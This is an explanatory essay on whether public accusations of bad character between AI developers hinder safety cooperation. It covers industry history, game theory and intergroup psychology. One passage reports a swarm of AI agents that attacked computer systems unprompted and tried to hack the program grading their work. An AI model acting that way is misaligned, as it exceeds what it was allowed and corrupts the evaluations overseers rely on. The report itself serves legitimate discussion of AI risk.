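# Villain framing of rival AI developers and its effect on safety cooperation

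## What villain framing is and what safety cooperation requires

Villain framing means describing a rival AI developer as reckless, dishonest or evil in character or motive, rather than criticising something specific it did. The rivals are mostly frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Chinese firms such as DeepSeek, and Elon Musk's xAI, which Musk folded into his rocket company SpaceX in 2026. These companies compete for customers, staff and investors, and their leaders have often attacked one another in public. Several of these leaders also say that AI could do catastrophic harm and that rivals will have to act together to prevent it.

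Safety cooperation is joint action by rivals to lower the risk from AI, such as sharing information about dangers, agreeing on common standards, or slowing down together. It is not obvious whether villain framing makes this harder, or how it would. A harsh accusation may be true, and it may shame a careless company into behaving better. Two companies whose leaders despise each other may still sign an agreement that suits both.

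### Three different accusations

In July 2025 xAI released its model Grok 4 without a system card, the document in which a developer reports how it tested a model for safety. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quotes Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who wrote that xAI had launched the model "without any documentation of their safety testing" and called this "reckless". Fortune (2025) also quotes his complaint that the launch broke with industry best practices. Marks was claiming that this act was unsafe. Anyone can check whether xAI published the document, and xAI could have answered the complaint by publishing it.

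"They are careless people" is a claim about disposition, and the same episode shows how easily the first claim turns into it. Marks's post called a launch reckless. Storyboard18's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn* (2025) ran the researchers' remarks under a headline about xAI's "'reckless' safety culture", which applied the word to a culture and named two companies as the accusers instead of the individual researchers. Showing that a company has a reckless culture takes evidence of a pattern of conduct, so one missing document cannot establish the claim, nor would one late document refute it.

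The third accusation, "they want something evil", concerns motive. In February 2026 Musk wrote that "Anthropic hates Western Civilization", according to the Miami Herald. Reports differ on whether he called the company evil (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*) or its AI (Morningstar, *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*), but the charge of hatred is aimed at the company. Outsiders cannot inspect a motive, and the accused has no obvious way to answer the charge, because good conduct can be dismissed as a disguise.

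Villain framing covers claims about a rival developer's disposition or motives, but not claims about its acts. The distinction is blurry because a word like "reckless" can describe either a launch or a person. A workable test is to ask what the accused would have to do for the accusation to no longer apply. If publishing a document or fixing a fault would be enough, the accusation is about an act. Calling an accusation villain framing does not imply that it is false, since some developers may really be careless or lie.

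A critic can condemn an act severely without casting anyone as a villain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, wrote about an incident at OpenAI, Anthropic's chief competitor. A swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei warned that a more capable swarm with the same faults could cause catastrophic damage. He also wrote that dismissing the incident as one company's failure would be a mistake, because similar but milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

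### Who is speaking

A developer that condemns a competitor is condemning a company it would have to cooperate with on safety. Listeners also have a reason to discount the accusation, because the developer may win customers or recruits if people believe it.

A government that condemns a foreign developer can also decide whether its own companies may deal with that developer. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a general slowdown. Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, reported a mild example of government condemnation in response: Chinese authorities dismissed their concerns as fearmongering, which comes close to accusing them of dishonesty. The US president and the chief executive of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, dismissed the concerns in the same way, so national rivalry is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

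Campaigners tend to address all developers at once, and some criticise only their conduct. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on their safety practices. In its July 2026 index, Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Other campaigners attack developers' character. *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people*, a post about those working on artificial general intelligence (AI that would match humans across most tasks), urged readers to "vilify the AGI leaders, devs, investors, and apologists". It blamed the reluctance to do so on friendship and a sense of shared tribe. Condemnation this broad does not set one developer against another and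 could conceivably unite them against a common critic, so its effects may differ a good deal from those of an insult between competitors.

### What each form of cooperation needs

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treated safety among AI companies as a collective action problem. Each company may prefer a world in which all of them develop AI carefully. But care costs time and money, and a company that is careful alone may lose its lead. (The analysis assumes that being first is worth at least a moderate amount. If it is worth little, the pressure to cut corners is weaker.) The paper names five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

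- developers trust one another;
- all of them gain a lot if all cooperate;
- a company that cooperates while others do not loses little;
- a company that cheats while others cooperate gains little;
- all of them lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

Villain framing directly affects trust. The other four conditions concern payoffs. An insult does not change a payoff, but it can change what a company believes about one, such as how badly a given rival would exploit an opening. So companies could cooperate despite considerable hostility if the payoffs were good enough, and even friendly companies could fail to cooperate if the payoffs were bad enough.

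The three forms of cooperation depend on trust in different ways. Information sharing means telling rivals about dangerous capabilities, incidents, vulnerabilities or safety methods. The sender needs confidence that the receiver will not exploit what it learns. A vulnerability report also shows how to carry out an attack, a competitor's sales team can use an account of an incident, and a description of a dangerous capability may reveal how the sender reached it. The sender is fully exposed to these risks as soon as it shares the information, because it cannot take the information back.

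Joint standards, meaning common rules for testing, auditing or releasing models, require companies to accept a common rule-maker. The companies don't have to like one another, but they must believe that the rules aren't being written for a competitor's benefit. Suspicion about this is easy to arouse. When Anthropic and OpenAI called for controls on AI in September 2026, ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raised the question of what the two companies stood to gain. Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards among themselves, and that democratic governments also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible. The Toda Peace Institute replied that authority over the most dangerous systems should lie with a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any single coalition, with the United Nations involved. Both sides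 want standards but disagree about whose rules the rest of the world would accept.

Race restraint, which the companies in 2026 call "pacing", means slowing or limiting one's own development on the expectation that rivals will do the same. Without that expectation, restraint just means falling behind. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* states that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone and that the world lacks the tools for a coordinated slowdown. The signatures of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, show that people at rival companies can agree on the problem. To solve it, each side must believe that the other would reciprocate. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

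Verification, or checking by inspection or measurement that a party keeps an agreement, can replace some of the missing trust. The first step of Amodei's plan is to give outside evaluators employee-level access so that they can report incidents and confirm that a company keeps its commitments. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). If inspection works well, a rival's opinion of the company's character should matter less, but the company must still agree to be inspected and accept the inspector.

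The effect on cooperation should therefore depend on what the rival is accused of. A company that thinks its rival is careless will doubt that the rival can keep a secret or a promise, but it has a strong reason to share safety methods, since a careless developer needs them most. A company that thinks its rival is dishonest will give no weight to a bare promise, but may still value a promise it can check through inspections. The most damaging belief is that the rival has an evil aim, because the company can then no longer assume that the rival wants to avoid the catastrophe.

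### Critch's argument about enmity

The plainest statement of how hostile talk might lead to disaster is a post that Critch published on 9 March 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum where many people concerned about AI risk write. Critch is a mathematician who heads the company Encultured AI and works part-time at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. He had raised the concern before, calling for "less vilification of OpenAI" in the full title of *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*.

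In *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, Critch (2026) proposed that promoting enmity leads to conflict, which leads to catastrophe. Enmity here has its everyday sense of treating a rival as an enemy. Critch distinguished it from conflict, which can be constructive because the parties may be working hard towards a solution that benefits both, whereas enemies generally do not look for one. Promoting enmity means drawing attention to it in ways that make it more likely. A speaker can do this without lying or being a party to the quarrel.

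Villain framing weakens cooperation by changing what each group believes about the other. When someone announces that the leaders of groups X and Y want to destroy each other, members of each group who believe it think it more likely that the other group is acting in bad faith. Each side then puts less effort into finding an arrangement that would benefit both, and comes to expect that it must destroy the other to reach its own goals. Critch illustrated the extreme case with utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome according to how much a person wants it. If Alice becomes convinced that *u*(Bob) = −*u*(Alice), she believes that any outcome that raises her utility lowers Bob's by the same amount, so no bargain could benefit them both. Her belief may be wrong, but it gives her no reason to negotiate, so she won't discover the error that way.

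Critch graded the promotion of enmity in five steps, using an imaginary speaker named Alice:

1. *None.* A member of a third group privately asks Alice whether the leaders of X and Y hate each other. She answers "I'm not sure", or that the question is one for them.
2. *Minimal.* Alice once tells a colleague with no connection to X or Y that she thinks the two leaders basically hate each other.
3. *Weak.* She tells the same thing to a few colleagues who do have connections to X and Y.
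4. *Moderate.* In a meeting that involves both groups, she says that X and Y obviously want to destroy each other if they can.
5. *Strong.* In a prominent post on social media, she tells the leader of X that the leader of Y hates them and wants to destroy them.

The levels of the scale differ mostly in audience. The same sentence is minimal in front of an outsider and weak in front of people with ties to the groups. The scale also grades the speaker's choice of words and setting, but it does not measure effects. Critch would still call the public post strong if everyone already believed in the enmity and the post changed few minds.

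Villain framing and the promotion of enmity overlap but are not the same. Calling a competitor careless is villain framing, but it does not imply that the competitor hates anybody. In Critch's one public example of promoting enmity, the speaker is not a developer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about AI, posted that the leaders of AI companies would discard Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, "like used toilet paper" if they could. A commenter on the post came closer to describing villain framing by distinguishing the claim that people are doing a bad thing from the claim that they are inherently inclined to do bad things. The commenter feared that someone who might have persuaded a developer to stop would come to see that developer as "beyond reach of communication and request".

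The post offers little evidence, and Critch was fairly open about that. He guessed that perhaps hundreds of people promote enmity around AI, but many of his observations came from private or semi-private conversations that he did not describe. He granted that it is hard to judge how much any one statement contributes, or whether the benefits of open discussion outweigh the harm. Some readers objected that naming an enemy can protect people. The post argues much less for the second link, from conflict to catastrophe, than for the first. Safety cooperation can also fail without conflict, as when two companies keep their incident reports to themselves.

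Askell and colleagues had noticed a similar but milder loop seven years earlier. They assumed for the sake of analysis that companies care only about profit, but said they did not find this plausible and warned that treating companies this way "can be self-fulfilling". Villain framing could also be self-fulfilling if a company that expects no credit for restraint stops exercising it.

### Telling the causes apart

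Hostile words and failed cooperation often occur together, but that alone does little to prove that one causes the other, because competition can produce both. Musk's remarks about Anthropic grew sharpest in February 2026, when Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. On 6 May SpaceX leased Anthropic a data centre with roughly 220,000 Nvidia chips, and Musk wrote that nobody he had met there "set off my evil detector". Analysts told Roytburg that the deal had little to do with Anthropic as a company. SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public, Grok could not fill the data centre, and the lease would bring in an estimated $3 billion to $4 billion a year. If the analysts are right, the insults and the praise both followed commercial interest. The insults did not stop a valuable deal three months later, but a lease is an easier test than safety cooperation, because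 the landlord gets paid and can go to court if it doesn't.

Real misconduct can also cause both villain framing and weaker cooperation. Axios reported the Future of Life Institute's finding that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful. A company that breaks its pledges invites harsh words and gives rivals a sound reason not to rely on its next pledge. Villain framing and weaker cooperation would then occur together even if the framing didn't affect anyone's decisions.

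A developer's failure to keep common standards can also come before the hostile remarks about it. xAI departed from the common practice of publishing a system card, and Marks then called that reckless. A tally of hostile remarks and failures would make this case look like evidence that villain framing causes such failures.

These explanations are also compatible. Competition may lead an executive to vilify a rival, which may then convince the executive's own staff that the rival would abuse any information they shared. In that case, competition is the underlying cause, and villain framing is one of the steps by which it reduces cooperation. The practical question is how much cooperation would return if only the framing changed.

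The most direct evidence that villain framing affects cooperation would be a change in hostile language, followed by a change in cooperation, while competition and conduct stayed the same. Companies seldom provide this, because their leaders tend to soften their language when their interests shift, as Musk did in May. Narrower observations could still help separate the possible explanations. If competition explains the failures to cooperate, companies should withhold information in proportion to its commercial value, regardless of who asks. If villain framing explains them, companies should also withhold information with no commercial value, such as a warning about a flaw in software they all use, and withhold it most from the rivals they have vilified. In that case, they should also reject a testing rule proposed by a vilified rival but accept the same rule from a neutral body. If misconduct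 explains the failures, cooperation should recover once the offender changes its conduct, even if the insults continue.

The public record for September 2026 fits the competition account better, though only loosely. Amodei, Altman and Musk all said within days of one another that AI development should slow down, seven months after Musk's remark about Western civilisation. ABC News listed global and domestic competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as the obstacles to a slowdown, but not personal hostility. However, a company risks very little by endorsing a slowdown in public, and we cannot learn from a news report what executives privately expect of one another. An experiment can get closer to those expectations by randomly assigning participants a hostile or neutral description of a partner. Because the assignment is random, neither competition nor past misconduct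 can explain a difference in how participants treat the partner. But the participants are usually volunteers playing for small sums, with no company to lose.

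## How leaders of American AI companies came to accuse one another

The leaders of the top American AI companies have far more to lose than volunteers in an experiment, and many of them know one another well. Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI with several others in 2015, and Dario Amodei worked there for more than four years before leaving to start Anthropic. In the early years they argued mostly about plans and who should hold power, but by 2026 they were accusing one another of lying and being evil.

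### OpenAI as an answer to Google

In 2015 Google seemed closer than anyone else to artificial general intelligence (AGI). It owned DeepMind, a London laboratory that Demis Hassabis had co-founded in 2010 to build AGI. On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk in an email that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public years later through litigation between the two men.

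Altman's argument combines distrust of Google, the leader at the time, with a belief that nobody can stop the technology. Someone who only distrusted Google might have campaigned against its project or asked governments to supervise it. But if the technology is coming anyway, that distrust becomes a reason to build a competitor.

Altman didn't accuse Google of any particular act. Musk's fear was more personal. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* describes him as obsessed with the idea that Hassabis and his corporate bosses would dominate the world's most powerful technology. This comes close to alleging an evil aim, although it concerned what Hassabis might do with AGI, not anything he had done. According to Axios, Hassabis was more interested in curing diseases and making scientific discoveries. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) recounts that he had expected scientists and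 global leaders to govern the laboratory that developed AI, and the public to see the results only after it had solved the big problems. If that is right, Hassabis wanted a slower and more cooperative path than the race he ended up in. But his good intentions would not have fully answered the worry, because Google owned the laboratory and could overrule him.

### Musk's break with OpenAI

Within two years, OpenAI's founders came to suspect Musk in the same way. According to OpenAI's published account of the dispute, they had realised by early 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing power, and they began negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company that could raise the money. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote to Musk that the structure under discussion could give him absolute control of AGI. They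 reminded him that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk had feared Hassabis could create. Musk had told them he did not want such control, but they thought his conduct in the negotiations suggested he did. Musk replied that he had had enough and would not go on funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying, because otherwise he was a fool paying for their start-up.

Sutskever and Brockman doubted Musk's motives, but they objected mainly to the powers he would hold, and he could have met that objection by accepting less control. When Musk left in early 2018, his own complaint was that OpenAI was too weak. In a January email he said it was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and he proposed attaching it to his car company, Tesla.

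Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of bad character after the company had succeeded. In a television interview in April 2023, he said that OpenAI was training its AI to lie, and he promised a "truth-seeking" alternative. He had registered xAI that March, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He could consistently want everyone to pause while preparing to compete in case they didn't, but this repeated the reasoning in Altman's 2015 email.

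Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in 2026. Musk, who by then ran a for-profit AI company himself, argued that nobody should trust Altman and Brockman with one. OpenAI says he had wanted a for-profit company too. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, remarked that a number of people would not want to put "the future of humanity in Mr. Musk's hands". Brockman testified that he had agreed with OpenAI's original promise to benefit humanity free from the need for financial returns. Axios reported that he also acknowledged his stake in OpenAI's for-profit arm might be worth more than $20 billion, perhaps closer to $30 billion.

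### The Countries Plan

As Musk was withdrawing in 2017, OpenAI looked for other funding. One proposal, which insiders called the Countries Plan, did much to turn Amodei against his colleagues.

The accusations grew out of an attempt at cooperation. In the autumn of 2017, an ethics and policy adviser whom Amodei had hired suggested to OpenAI's leaders that the laboratory could coordinate first among AI companies and then with the US government, which might lead to an international regime for advanced AI. Brockman saw this as a way to raise funds by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, so as not to destabilise the world order. Amodei considered a sale to Russia or China close to treason and thought about resigning. This account comes from an article by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, which To Vima republished.

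Kevin Roose, a journalist who interviewed more than 150 people for his book *The AGI Chronicles*, gave a fuller account in The Atlantic in September 2026. The Chinese business writer 龙 summarised it in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*. Five people told Roose that Brockman and Sutskever had proposed an auction at which the United States and other major powers would bid for rights to OpenAI's future AGI. The two men reasoned that governments would eventually take AGI from private companies for national security, so OpenAI might as well sell it first and use the money. In December 2017 Amodei emailed them and other executives to say that the plan would intensify an arms race, could lead to human rights atrocities and would undermine OpenAI's moral legitimacy.

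Amodei's email objected to the plan as unsafe, and OpenAI met that objection by dropping the plan when Microsoft became an investor. But Amodei did not forget that Brockman and Sutskever had seriously discussed something he found morally repugnant, and he continued to see that discussion as evidence of their character.

OpenAI disputes the story. It told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. The New Yorker, which reviewed documents from the time, had published a similar account in April 2026. OpenAI responded to that account by saying that "ideas were batted around at a high level" about ways to encourage cooperation between nations, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*. The two sides may be describing different stages of one discussion. According to 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大*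 (2026), another Chinese summary of Roose's article, OpenAI's managers first imagined a consortium of countries that would develop AGI together and share the benefits, and only later considered letting countries compete for priority access.

Some of the witnesses have reasons to think badly of OpenAI. Jack Clark was OpenAI's policy director and is now a senior figure at Anthropic. He called the plan "a prisoner's dilemma" because it would make refusing to fund OpenAI dangerous for a country. Futurism's *Puppet Masters* recounts that OpenAI had already fired Leopold Aschenbrenner when he spoke publicly in 2024 of a planned bidding war between the United States, China and Russia. He had also joined the company years after the plan. The documents and Amodei's email are stronger evidence than these recollections, but they show only that executives discussed a sale, not that they were close to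 holding one.

Some press coverage went well beyond this evidence. PC Gamer's headline compared OpenAI to a villain from the video game *Call of Duty*, and Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* described the anecdote as close to comic-book villainy.

### How distrust of Altman led to Anthropic

Over the next three years, Amodei came to object mainly to what he saw as Altman's dishonesty. When Musk left in 2018, Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. He then learned that Altman had told both men they could fire him if he did a bad job. Amodei thought this contradicted the promise. During the private test of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, Altman gave Amodei a list of approved customers, and Amodei said he later found a longer one.

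The most serious dispute was over a promise in OpenAI's charter that if another organisation came close to building safe AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. While OpenAI was negotiating a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, Amodei wanted the contract to say that Microsoft could not block OpenAI from merging with such an organisation. The contract did not say so, and Amodei concluded that Altman had misled him about the negotiations. Altman says he doesn't remember the dispute, according to 量子位.

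Amodei's colleagues had complaints of their own, and by 2020 each side was making claims about the other's character. Former co-workers told Roose that Amodei presented his opinions as the morally right course, so anyone who disagreed seemed not to care about safety. Managers suspected him of using safety to gain power. Altman accused Amodei and his sister Daniela, who also worked at OpenAI, of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it and called in the executive Altman had named as his source. According to Hagey, she said she had no idea what he was talking about, and Altman then denied having made the accusation. In a formal review, Brockman accused Daniela Amodei of abusing her power to create bureaucratic processes, and she rebutted him point by point.

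Amodei's conditions for staying at OpenAI were that he report directly to the board, that he not work with Brockman, and that the safety team be able to veto product launches. OpenAI did not accept them. In December 2020 he and six colleagues announced at a staff meeting that they were leaving to found a company focused on safety, and OpenAI cut off their access before the meeting ended. In a memo from his last weeks there, Amodei distinguished "market companies" such as OpenAI, which try to improve the world by selling products, from "public-good companies", which would do safety research and address the dangers of AGI. His ideal was three-quarters public good and one-quarter market.

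In the exit agreement, both sides reportedly promised not to disparage each other in public, and much of Amodei's harshest language has since become public through leaks. In internal messages he called Altman and OpenAI "evil". When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, an Anthropic communications executive asked Amodei to delete such remarks in case they leaked. Some OpenAI employees privately described the Amodeis as power-hungry, and as hypocritical for warning about AI while speeding up the race.

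By then Sutskever had come to agree with Amodei about Altman. In the autumn of 2023 he sent other board members memos about Altman. One opened with a list of bad patterns of behaviour, the first of which was "Lying", according to Tech Brew. The board dismissed Altman, but he returned within days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave, and Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal. A law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded another company, Safe Superintelligence.

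### The quarrels of early 2026

The rivalry became a public spectacle with the Super Bowl on 8 February 2026. After OpenAI decided to put advertisements in ChatGPT, Anthropic ran a campaign mocking chatbots that slip sales pitches into personal advice, with the tagline "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." The four films were titled *Betrayal*, *Deception*, *Treachery* and *Violation*, and none named OpenAI. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*, described the episode as the start of a "trash talk era" in AI.

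The advertisements criticised a business decision, but their titles implied bad faith. Altman objected that OpenAI would never insert advertising in the way the films showed. He also called the campaign "clearly dishonest" and accused Anthropic of "doublespeak", so the argument moved from OpenAI's plans to Anthropic's honesty. Musk criticised Anthropic the same week in his post about the company and Western civilisation, though he did not object to the advertisements. He complained that Anthropic's model was prejudiced against several groups, including white people and men. That claim can be checked as long as it is about the product and not about what the company hates.

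On 19 February, at a summit in New Delhi, Prime Minister Narendra Modi and the technology leaders on stage joined hands and raised them for a photograph. Altman and Amodei, who stood side by side, touched elbows instead. Altman later said he had been confused about what to do. People widely shared the picture as proof of a feud, although neither man had accused the other of anything there.

The harshest exchange followed a week later. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Hegseth said he was declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. That day Amodei wrote to his staff that OpenAI's messaging was "mendacious" and "safety theater". *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman,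 2026) reports that he called many of Altman's statements "straight up lies". According to DT Next's *For OpenAI's Altman, Anthropic's Amodei competition getting deeply personal*, he also wrote that Anthropic had lost out because it would not offer the Trump administration "dictator-style praise", which he said Altman had been willing to give.

An outsider with access to OpenAI's contract could have checked part of the memo, because whether the contract really limited surveillance and autonomous weapons depended on its wording. But Amodei also wrote that the episode was "an example of who they really are" and matched a pattern he had often seen in Altman. He was accusing OpenAI's leaders of being dishonest by character, and a better contract would not have refuted that.

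Both men soon made concessions. Altman maintained that OpenAI's agreement contained real protections, but he admitted that the hasty announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI revised the terms. He also said that the government should not have labelled Anthropic a risk. After the memo leaked in early March, Amodei apologised for its tone and said that it did not reflect his considered views, but he did not say that the accusation of lying was false.

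Reporting from later that month suggests that the memo was part of a pattern. Hagey found that Amodei had spent recent months comparing OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product. He had also called Brockman's $25 million donation to a pro-Trump political group "evil" and compared the lawsuit between Musk and Altman to the fight between Hitler and Stalin. The tobacco comparison is an allegation about motive because it implies that rivals know they are doing harm. It also had a commercial use, since Anthropic's internal brand strategy was to present the company as the "healthy alternative".

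### Whether distrust explains the new companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began with someone arguing that an existing leader was unfit to control AI, and each founding added a competitor. According to VandeHei, Amodei now believes that he must reach powerful AI before "the reckless" do, though it is unclear whether he means China or Altman. Founders have an obvious reason to present themselves as the more responsible alternative, so this explanation needs to be tested against other motives they may have had.

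The timing supports the story for OpenAI and Anthropic. Altman expressed his distrust of Google in a private email before OpenAI was founded, and Amodei objected to the Countries Plan three years before Anthropic was founded, so neither was advertising a company at the time. The case for xAI is weaker. Musk had sought control of OpenAI and predicted its failure when he left, and he attacked its honesty most loudly after it became the leader.

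Money seems a poor explanation for the early decisions, because OpenAI started as a non-profit and in 2021 Amodei expected Anthropic to remain a laboratory of about 50 people. It can explain more of what came later. After Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, each of its seven founders held stock worth more than $20 billion, according to 钛媒体's *硅谷最昂贵的一场分手*. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens the suggestion that money motivates them, but the company still needs to beat its rivals.

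Status and power are harder to rule out as motives. Amodei resented receiving too little credit at OpenAI, and got angry in 2018 when Altman and Brockman left him out of a meeting with Barack Obama. The Decoder, reviewing Hagey's account, found plenty of evidence that safety drove the split, but also a history of personal slights and power struggles. These motives are hard to separate, because a veto over product launches would have made OpenAI more cautious and also given Amodei more power.

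Disagreement about research does little to explain the accusations. In a 2017 essay, Amodei argued that machine intelligence depends on scale, and the idea shaped OpenAI's work on language models. Anthropic continued in the same direction. The two camps disagreed about how quickly to release models and who should decide. Hassabis doubted that scaling would work, but he took no part in the quarrels of early 2026.

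Distrust is also neither necessary nor sufficient for founding a company. DeepMind's founders had no leading rival to distrust in 2010. In 2019, when Amodei had already lost faith in OpenAI's leaders, he considered moving to DeepMind, the laboratory that OpenAI's founders had set out to beat. That move would not have added a competitor. His colleague Jared Kaplan suggested starting their own company.

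A new company's rivals react to it whatever its founders intended. In late 2022 OpenAI heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman immediately ordered his staff to speed up a competing product, and two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic's leaders have said they were holding back their chatbot at the time, partly to avoid setting off a race.

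## How people misjudge the motives of a rival group

The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic first objected to each other's plans and later condemned each other's character. Psychologists have seen the same change in boys at a summer camp, in voters and in peoples at war. Competition can start this change, but people also misread why their rivals act and overestimate how much their rivals dislike them. These errors could lead one developer to see another as a villain on weak evidence, although a particular accusation may still be true.

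### The Robbers Cave experiment

In 1954 the social psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his team took 22 boys, most of them eleven years old, to a camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. Sherif explained in *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* that he chose healthy boys who had never met and who came from similar, settled families, so that old grudges or personal troubles could not account for the results. The staff divided the boys into two groups, which named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles, and kept them apart at first.

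The staff then announced a tournament, with a trophy for the winning group and a medal and a knife for each of its members. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1954) records what happened day by day. The boys traded insults from the first baseball game, but the winners still gave three cheers for the losers. After losing a tug-of-war that evening, the Eagles burned the Rattlers' flag. The Rattlers raided the Eagles' cabin the next night, and the Eagles raided theirs the morning after. By the end, neither group wanted to eat in the same hall as the other.

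The boys also blamed their rivals for things that nobody had done. When the water felt unusually cold during a morning swim, the Eagles accused the Rattlers of putting ice in it. After one Eagle stubbed his toes several times, they accused the Rattlers of throwing rocks into the creek. The Eagles had just found their own flag in the water, where the Rattlers had left it after burning it, and this real offence probably made the imaginary ones easier to believe. The groups also disagreed about how long the second tug-of-war had lasted. Both had sat down and dug in their feet for 48 minutes, but the median guess was 30 minutes among the Eagles, who had nearly won, and an hour among the Rattlers, who had nearly lost.

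To reduce the hostility, the staff first brought the groups together for meals, films and fireworks. Seven such meetings did no good, and two of the meals turned into food fights. The staff then gave the boys superordinate goals, Sherif's term for goals that both groups badly wanted and neither could reach alone. They cut off the camp's drinking water so that boys from both groups had to find the fault. Later the groups pooled their resources to get a film, and worked together to start a truck that was supposed to fetch their food.

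The shared tasks worked much better. At the end of the tournament, 53% of the Rattlers' ratings of the Eagles were unfavourable, and after the shared tasks only 4.5% were. The Eagles' unfavourable ratings of the Rattlers fell from 76.9% to 22.6%. Most boys still chose friends from their own group, but the share of the Rattlers' choices that went to Eagles rose from 6.4% to 36.4%. Mason, who had become the Eagles' leader during the tournament, wanted the groups to stay apart, but the others followed him less and less as relations improved.

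Sherif left out two remedies that people often suggest for feuding companies. He did not give the boys favourable information about the other group, because he thought such information did little unless it bore on the groups' current goals. He also did not have the leaders negotiate a settlement. He argued that a leader who gets too far out of step with the group while negotiating will lose his followers. The experiment therefore does not show whether either remedy works.

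Gina Perry, a psychologist and writer who tracked down some of the boys, thinks the adults contributed more to the conflict than Sherif intended. Sherif and colleagues reported that they had manipulated the scores to keep the contest close and had arranged for the Eagles to win. In *The view from the boys*, Perry (2014) adds that the organisers picked athletic boys because they expected them to be more competitive, and that staff supplied the matches for flag burning, whereas in the original report an Eagle found them. At an earlier camp in 1953, staff pulled down a tent, hoping one group would blame the other. But the boys resented the staff, one boy found a notebook of observations about the groups, and Sherif stopped the study.

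The boys in the failed 1953 study also competed, but they blamed the people who had set up the contest. Whether competitors come to hate each other may therefore depend on whom they blame for the competition, and an AI company could blame investors or governments instead of its rivals for the race. Robbers Cave involved only two groups and had no comparison camp without a tournament. It shows that competition can produce hostility when adults encourage it, but not how often competition does so by itself.

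### Favouritism without competition

People favour their own group even when there is nothing to compete for. In 1971 Henri Tajfel and his colleagues in Bristol told schoolboys that they were being grouped by their preference for paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, but assigned them at random. Each boy then divided points, which were worth money, between two other boys. He knew only their code numbers and groups, and he could not give himself anything. Most boys gave more to members of their own group. Many accepted fewer points for their own group if that kept it ahead of the other.

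People favour their own side even in minimal groups, whose members share nothing but a label. This suggests that a company's staff would favour their own side without any race or insult. But people can give a teammate more money without believing that the other team is wicked. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, separated favouritism from hostility using games in which football fans and party supporters could keep their money, help their own group or act against the other group. Hostility played a part, but its size depended on how strong the enmity already was and whether the conflict was moral. AI developers who present their competition as a struggle between the responsible and the reckless are making it a moral conflict.

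### Love on our side, hatred on theirs

Whether people see their rivals as wicked depends on how they explain their rivals' actions. In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) proposed that each side in a conflict thinks it acts mainly out of love for its own people, while its opponents act mainly out of hatred.

Researchers asked 285 American Democrats and Republicans to rate love and hate as motives of one of the two parties on a scale from 1 to 7. People rating their own party rated love at 4.47 and hate at 3.63. People rating the other party did almost exactly the reverse, with love at 3.53 and hate at 4.56. Surveys of 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians about violence around Gaza found the same pattern, although the Palestinians thought hate motivated their own side nearly as much as love did (3.29 against 3.34 on a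 four-point scale).

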